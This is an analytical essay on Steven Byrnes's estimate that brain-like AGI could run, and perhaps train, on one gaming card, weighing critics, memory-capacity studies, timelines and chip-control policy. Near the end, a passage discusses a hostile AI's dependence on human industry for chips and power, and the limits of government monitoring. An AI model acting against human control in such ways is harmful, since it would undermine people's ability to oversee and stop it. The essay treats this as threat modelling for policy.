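His figure of 3e11 FLOP for a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 looks too low. The forward pass alone takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5e11 in total, and the backward pass used in learning normally takes about twice that. Cannell's 8e11 is closer to the combined total of roughly 1e12. With 8e11, GPT-3's lead shrinks from a factor of ten to about four. If the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Byrnes's range, the brain leads by a factor of nearly three. Either way, the result is evidence against a saving of many orders of magnitude, which is what Byrnes needed to show.

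However, we can infer little about bandwidth from this comparison. If a card had room for the whole 100 GB version of GPT-3, fetching the parameters would take a tenth of a second per forward pass, while the arithmetic would take about four thousandths. That is still fast enough for human speech, since someone narrating at 160 words a minute says less than one word in 0.3 seconds. Cannell's objection therefore seems weak for using existing knowledge. It is stronger for learning, because he thinks the brain's larger network lets it learn from about 100 times less data.

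Cannell also found it implausible that an LLM could hold 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, given that people are more capable. Byrnes answered that people's advantage is in working out how to do unfamiliar tasks, and he attributed this mostly to differences in the learning algorithm. He acknowledged the rival view that this ability is stored knowledge about how to learn. He said he thought that view was mostly wrong but would not try to convince anyone.

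### The corrections of June 2024

In June 2024, Byrnes added two corrections to the post. One came from Gunnar Zarncke, who had reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books nearly word for word. At 1 MB per book, that is 9 GB of plain text. Byrnes thought compression might reduce it to about 3 GB, but Peek had also memorised telephone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows whether he stored words or images of the pages. Byrnes no longer felt confident in 10 GB and raised his upper limit to 100 GB.

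The books alone don't require so large an increase. At one bit per character, 9,000 of them contain about 1.1 GB. Taking that in at Zheng and Meister's general figure of 10 bits per second would require 29 years without sleep, so the story fits badly with that figure. It fits better with the 28 to 45 bits per second they list for reading, at which it would take six to ten years. Zarncke also remarked that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had read. An AGI meant for science might need to be better at drawing connections and need much less verbatim recall.

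In his other correction, which has larger consequences, Byrnes wrote that he had been sloppy about the difference between useful stored information and storage capacity. For example, an LLM with 1e11 randomly initialized parameters that has trained on a single token (a word or part of one) has an enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing.

He had also come to see why spare capacity helps a system learn. A small part of the cortex's memory might hold the model of the world that a person believes and acts on, while the rest might track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them gradually builds up. A system without room for these hypotheses could not detect that evidence building up. This would also explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. They can discard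 the failed hypotheses once training is over.

In the 2023 comments, hold_my_fish had already argued that capacity mattered more than stored information, citing a theory of neural networks with infinite capacity. Byrnes replied that people can do the theory's calculations in finite memory, so an oversized network might have a compact equivalent. hold_my_fish answered that the time these calculations take grows with the square of the number of training examples, which rules out large datasets. This is an example of the trade Cannell described.

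Byrnes still kept his probabilities of 75% and 85%. He had already lowered them a little before publication because Cannell's criticism puzzled him, and after the correction that vague doubt mostly became a specific one about bandwidth. He expects an AGI to keep learning on the job, so he could not treat the hypotheses as a problem only for training. He relied instead on his guess that they matter for fewer than 1% of spikes, which he based partly on his view that the cortex updates itself only where something surprises it. The rest of the time, the AGI could consult a much smaller store containing only its main beliefs. But rarely consulted hypotheses still take up space, so the 1% figure helps with bandwidth more than with capacity.

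### What 100 GB means for one card

Byrnes said that he already had enough room for error to absorb the change from 10 GB to 100 GB. The change does seem to affect whether one graphics card is enough, since an RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and 100 GB would need five of them. One card's bandwidth would be enough to read all 100 GB ten times per second, or three times during a 0.3-second thought. A gaming PC could keep the dormant part in its main memory, but it would then have to fetch memories over a much slower link.

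Five cards may not be enough, because neural networks don't store information perfectly compactly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how many bits each model removed from the description of its training data, and increased the data until that number stopped rising. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

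Other measurements are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with parameters cut to 8 bits, but only 0.7 when they were cut to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on its own small transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. Across these measurements, GPT-3's capacity would be 15 to 79 GB, so Byrnes's guess of 100 GB was reasonable. None of the papers tests his guess that a person knows a hundredth as much as GPT-3.

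An AGI that stored two bits of information in each 8-bit parameter would need four times as much memory as the information itself takes up. Byrnes's original 10 GB estimate already includes this overhead, since he got it by scaling down the size of a compressed LLM, but estimates based on what people take in or remember leave it out.

| Assumption | Memory needed | RTX 4090s to hold it |
|---|---|---|
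| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 1 |
| Zheng and Meister's total of 5 GB, stored as in an LLM | 20 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes's 2024 limit, stored perfectly compactly | 100 GB | 5 |
| Byrnes's 2024 limit, stored as in an LLM | 400 GB | 17 |
| Zheng and Meister's capacity of all synapses, 5 bits each | 50 TB | about 2,100 |

A brain-like AGI might store information more efficiently or less efficiently than an LLM, and there is some reason to think it would behave differently. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until their capacity is full, and only then begin to learn general patterns. Zheng and Meister's figures imply that a brain has about 10,000 times more capacity than it ever needs, yet people still generalise. Either the brain's usable capacity is much smaller than its synapse count suggests, as Byrnes thinks, or its learning algorithm can generalise before its capacity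 is full.

### Language models on gaming cards

LLMs show how much ability engineers have fit into a card's memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on one gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For an RTX 4090, the size limit was about 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The parameters took up about 14 of the card's 22 GiB, and most of the rest held a running record of the text in progress, which could more than double in size with the long outputs of reasoning models. Epoch AI also warned that developers may tune small models to particular tests, so the real gap could be longer.

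More recent figures cover open models of any size, including those far too large for one card. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 62% with about 22 billion. This supports Byrnes's expectation that the memory needed for a given ability falls quickly once people know how to produce it. Facts are harder to compress, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites evidence that the number a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. At 0.7 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model would hold only about 2.4 GB of facts. Small models do well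 anyway, which fits Byrnes's view that capability depends only partly on stored information. But these models had finished training before they were put to use, so they don't show how much spare capacity a brain-like AGI would need to keep learning.

### Byrnes's list of doubts

Byrnes ranked the ways his estimate for the card might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The missing principle already discussed came first, and unknown unknowns came second. Third was the possibility that his reasoning about memory is deeply confused, in which case one should count synapses after all and expect an AGI to need 10 to 100 TB, enough to fill about 400 to 4,200 cards. Fourth was the overcomplicated algorithm. His example was attention, which AI researchers had combined with many other components before a 2017 paper showed that most of those components were unnecessary. Cannell's objection came last,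 and Byrnes admitted to "some vague lingering doubts" about it even after replying to it.

The list covers only errors of a thousandfold or more, but a much smaller error in the memory estimate would refute the claim that an AGI would fit on a single card. If an AGI had to keep 30 GB ready for immediate use, three times the original estimate, it would not fit on an RTX 4090.

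## 2025 and 2026: cheap training, timelines and the control of chips

The 2023 estimate left open how much compute it takes to produce an AGI. Byrnes raised a puzzle about this at the end of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer then does in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million", about seven orders of magnitude higher, apparently by extrapolating from LLMs.

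Byrnes had no good explanation, beyond saying that different algorithms are different. In June 2023 he added a possible one that the researcher Carl Shulman, among others, had proposed. The formulas for balancing an LLM's size against its data suggest that a network with the brain's capacity should train for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes long before that. Byrnes thought there was some truth in this, but he doubted that the brain's capacity is large enough for the explanation to hold, and he saw no reason why the cortex should follow formulas fitted to transformers.

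The ratio determines whether an AGI that takes little compute to run also takes little to train. A card just fast enough to run an AGI at human speed would take 20 years to train one if the ratio is 20, and 300 million years if it is 300 million.

### Training on a gaming card

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, a post subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", explicitly endorsed the low ratio. He guessed that a human-level AGI would need about one consumer gaming card, both to train from scratch and to run, and 1,000 times less training compute than the LLMs of 2022. His reference point was GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP, which puts his guess at 2e22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the 1e24 FLOP he had used for a human lifetime in 2021. He didn't defend the number in the post, but referred readers to the 2023 estimate.

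| Hardware | Time for 2e22 FLOP at full rated speed | Byrnes's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 (8.3e13 FLOP/s) | 7.6 years | "many months" |
| Ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre cards (about 1e16 FLOP/s together) | 23 days | "a couple weeks" |

The second row fits his claim fairly well, though real programs seldom get much more than half of a card's rated speed. The first row doesn't fit, partly because the H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the RTX 4090 figure is for 32-bit. At 16 bits the RTX 4090 is two to four times faster, which still leaves two to four years.

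The total of 2e22 FLOP is consistent with his estimate of the brain's compute, since 20 years at 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s comes to between 6e21 and 6e22 FLOP. The shorter training times depend on further assumptions. To fit 20 years of learning into ten months, a single card would have to run the AGI at 24 times human speed, which uses up some of his unexplained hundredfold saving. He also expects to train many copies in parallel and combine their experiences. Brains can't do this, so they are no evidence that the brain's algorithm allows it.

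### A date that depends on an insight

Cotra could turn her estimate into a date because she thought compute was the main limit. If Byrnes is right, the necessary chips are already on sale, but researchers still lack a necessary idea. His timeline is "probably 5 to 25 years", though he adds that nobody knows.

He supports the low end by pointing out that only five years separated the first LLMs in 2018 from GPT-4 in 2023. In that time the field also built huge data centres and trained a large pool of specialists, which a new method could use from the start. For the high end, he thinks simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time. His examples include wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

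Hardware may still affect the date indirectly. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3e23 FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 (at that price, 2e22 FLOP cost about $13,000) and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many groups can therefore afford repeated experiments at that scale for the first time. The commenter nevertheless gave AGI only about a 20% chance within a decade if progress in LLMs fizzled out. Another objected that neuroscience, an old field, has not yet found the brain's core algorithm, so there is no compelling reason to expect it to do so in the next ten years. Byrnes's argument about compute does not rule out a longer wait.

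### Would weaker versions come first?

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. He guesses that once it clearly matters, getting to superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work and two years or less. Superintelligence here means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

This goes well beyond his 2023 claim, in which he allowed three years for optimisation. In 2025 he expected researchers to find the easy optimisations beforehand, while the method still seemed irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten.

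Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the main reply in the comments. He expects an incomplete, much less efficient version of the new method to arrive first. Companies would run it, perhaps combined with LLMs, on the clusters they had built for LLMs. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Progress would be slow because researchers would have to get from an algorithm 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to one that matches it.

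Both sides cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing itself. Byrnes observed that once it played like a skilled human, it took very little extra work to make it strongly superhuman. Greenblatt estimated that this improvement in Go took 30 to 300 times more compute and moved AlphaZero from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median player. When AIs match top human experts more generally, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute, or a large data centre instead of one gaming card.

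Byrnes answered that a system missing important parts would do nothing that LLMs can't, so the slow work would happen before anyone noticed. Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful by itself. If there are 20, a system with ten might be a mediocre or very expensive AGI. Someone else replied that a copied steam engine may not run until the last piece is added, even though engineers developed the original from cruder machines that ran. The analogy shows that the evolutionary argument isn't decisive, but not that the brain is like a steam engine.

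Greenblatt had also pointed to the years of research it took to improve LLMs, whose core idea is simple. Byrnes examined those improvements in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026. He concluded that changes to the core learning algorithm had probably yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction to model size. He attributed much of the remaining progress to better data, or to fitting programs to particular hardware, which brings no further gains once a chip is fully used. One of his checks was nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He thought this 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for hardware-specific optimisation and 8 for data.

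He concluded that researchers tend to get near a method's limit quickly, and that they would do so even faster with a brain-like method because it needs little data and allows cheap experiments. He called the LLM case weak evidence. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a much higher estimate of progress. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. That figure includes training after pretraining, and some of it may reflect small models learning from the output of larger ones.

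At the traditional estimate of threefold progress a year, closing Greenblatt's thousandfold gap would take more than six years. Even at the fastest rate, sixtyfold, it would take about 20 months, during which the owners of large clusters could do things that the owner of a gaming card could not. For Byrnes's argument to avoid this delay, the first impressive version must start much closer to the brain's efficiency, and the history of LLMs can't show whether it will.

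### Do brains really learn from less data?

In June 2026 Samuel Knoche disputed the training claim on different grounds in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*. He argues that people seem to learn from so little data mainly because the usual comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning about the world. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of tokens. But Knoche estimates that the child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the LLM's training text contains.

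Knoche cited an experiment by Dubey and colleagues on how much prior knowledge matters. They disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise them. The time players took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. Machines can also learn from little experience by practising inside a learned model of their environment. EfficientZero V2 beat the average human score across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, although people still scored higher on 11 of them.

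Such methods generally need less data because they use more computation on each example. Knoche therefore expected training an AGI to take at least a thousand times the compute that the best consumer card could supply, but found it plausible that the finished system would fit on one. This is close to accepting Byrnes's claim about the compute needed to run an AGI while rejecting his claim about the compute needed to train it.

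Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much computation the brain does, and much less on how little data it uses. He also noted that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else. This is a strong objection to counting all visual input as training data. He added that no existing general-purpose algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche agreed that a few algorithmic ideas were missing but didn't expect them to be very different from current ones.

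The point about extra computation per example is a weaker objection to Byrnes's argument than it first appears. If a brain learns by replaying memories or imagining outcomes, it does so with its own neurons, and an estimate of its lifetime computation already includes that work. The estimate does not include evolution. Knoche argued that engineers would have to recreate some of the drives and expectations that people are born with, which would take some compute. Neither author calculated how much, and the figure of three orders of magnitude is a judgement.

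### The premise about language models

Byrnes believes LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever their makers add to them. In 2025 his example of a superintelligence was an AI that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He declined to argue for his view of LLMs and said the answer would probably be clear "quite soon".

Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that resists great effort. Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude, an LLM, did much of the work, and he said it pulled far ahead towards the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the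 Riemann Hypothesis*). The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, which it described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

He had already suggested how to interpret such results in the comments on his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He wrote that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the LLM proofs of that time, because the proofs used concepts people already had. He contrasted these proofs with two centuries of number theory, and with AlphaZero, which rebuilt from scratch and surpassed centuries of knowledge about Go and chess. He still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". But he found it hard to predict from this what LLMs would fail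 to do, which makes the view hard to test.

The Riemann proof makes Byrnes's premise less likely but doesn't refute it, since one theorem is not a new field of mathematics and a human was guiding the work. It is stronger evidence against a secondary claim from 2025, that LLMs would help find the next paradigm only as a research tool, like a programming library or a search engine. A system that can do much of the work on a proof that eluded mathematicians for over 160 years might also help find the brain's algorithm, which would make the early part of his 5 to 25 year range, or something shorter, more likely.

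None of this affects how much compute a brain-like algorithm would need to train or run. If LLMs reach AGI first, the first AGI will come from large data centres, but Byrnes's algorithm could still turn out to need little compute when someone finds it later. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) kept his main threat model from earlier years. He still thinks the core of human intelligence is a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that it is more powerful than LLMs.

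### What the control of chips could achieve

Byrnes was interested in compute largely because of its policy implications. Governments can hope to monitor everyone able to run an AGI if it needs thousands of expensive cards, but not if it needs one gaming card, short of extreme surveillance. The number of chips also affects how long a hostile AI would depend on people for power and replacement parts. If controlling each robot took 10,000 cards, the AI would need human industry for a long time. If each AGI needed only one card, the chips that already exist could run hundreds of millions of them.

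His other policy concern was the compute overhang. Some people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had argued that developing AGI sooner would be safer because fewer chips would be available when it arrived. Byrnes answered in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that it was too late for this, since the overhang was already enormous.

Byrnes considered two reasons why cheap AGI might matter less than it seems. The first is that large, responsible organisations would always have stronger systems than careless individuals. He replied that some kinds of damage depend on what an AI can do in absolute terms, and that powerful institutions often fail to use their power for protection, as when they failed to ban experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The second is that only the first AGIs matter, and these will barely run on the world's largest clusters. He thought a start-up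 or university group might well get there first, because people try out far more ideas on small clusters. This second reply depends on his being right in his argument with Greenblatt.

By 2025 Byrnes expected that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Existing rules set thresholds far above his figure of 2e22 FLOP for a training run. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP, 500 times his figure, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 1e26. The European Commission's rough guide to what counts as a general-purpose model is 1e23 FLOP, which is still five times too high to cover such a run.

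A draft treaty by MIRI's governance team is much stricter. It would cap training runs at 1e24 FLOP and require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s. Byrnes's ten H100s would fall below the monitoring threshold, and his training run would use a fiftieth of the permitted compute. The treaty's restrictions on AI research are more relevant to his scenario, but he thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results. He notes that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

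The treaty's drafters wanted limits on research partly because they assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, which would steadily weaken any cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) questions that assumption. It draws on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that most efficiency gains in pretraining came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The Transformer, for example, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 1e15 FLOP and 28 times at 1e17. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold as companies scaled up their training runs, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. If future algorithms behave similarly, a cap on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, and would therefore stay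 effective for longer than the drafters expected.

This is good evidence about successors to today's LLMs. It is weaker evidence about an algorithm that, by assumption, already works at the scale of one human life. It could still matter for discovering such an algorithm, because an advantage that appears only in larger runs is easy to miss in the small experiments Byrnes worries about. But by his figures, even the full-scale run would cost a university group very little.

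Chip controls would be more effective if Byrnes's critics are right. The early, inefficient systems Greenblatt describes would need large clusters, which governments can find. Knoche's minimum for training is a thousand times what an RTX 4090 computes in a year, or about 3e24 FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's cap but below the EU's threshold. Controls on training would also slow the development of LLMs, which now look more likely to reach AGI first than they did in 2025.

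However, if brain-like AGI takes little compute to run but a lot to train, those controls also depend on keeping trained models secret. Byrnes expected in 2023 that their parameters would leak sooner or later, and that people could then adapt a stolen AGI with far less compute than it took to train. If training takes little compute too, the algorithm is the secret that matters. In 2025 he thought a deliberate slowdown would require one group to be far ahead, keep its method hidden and use its lead for safety tests, and he expected this to gain months at best.
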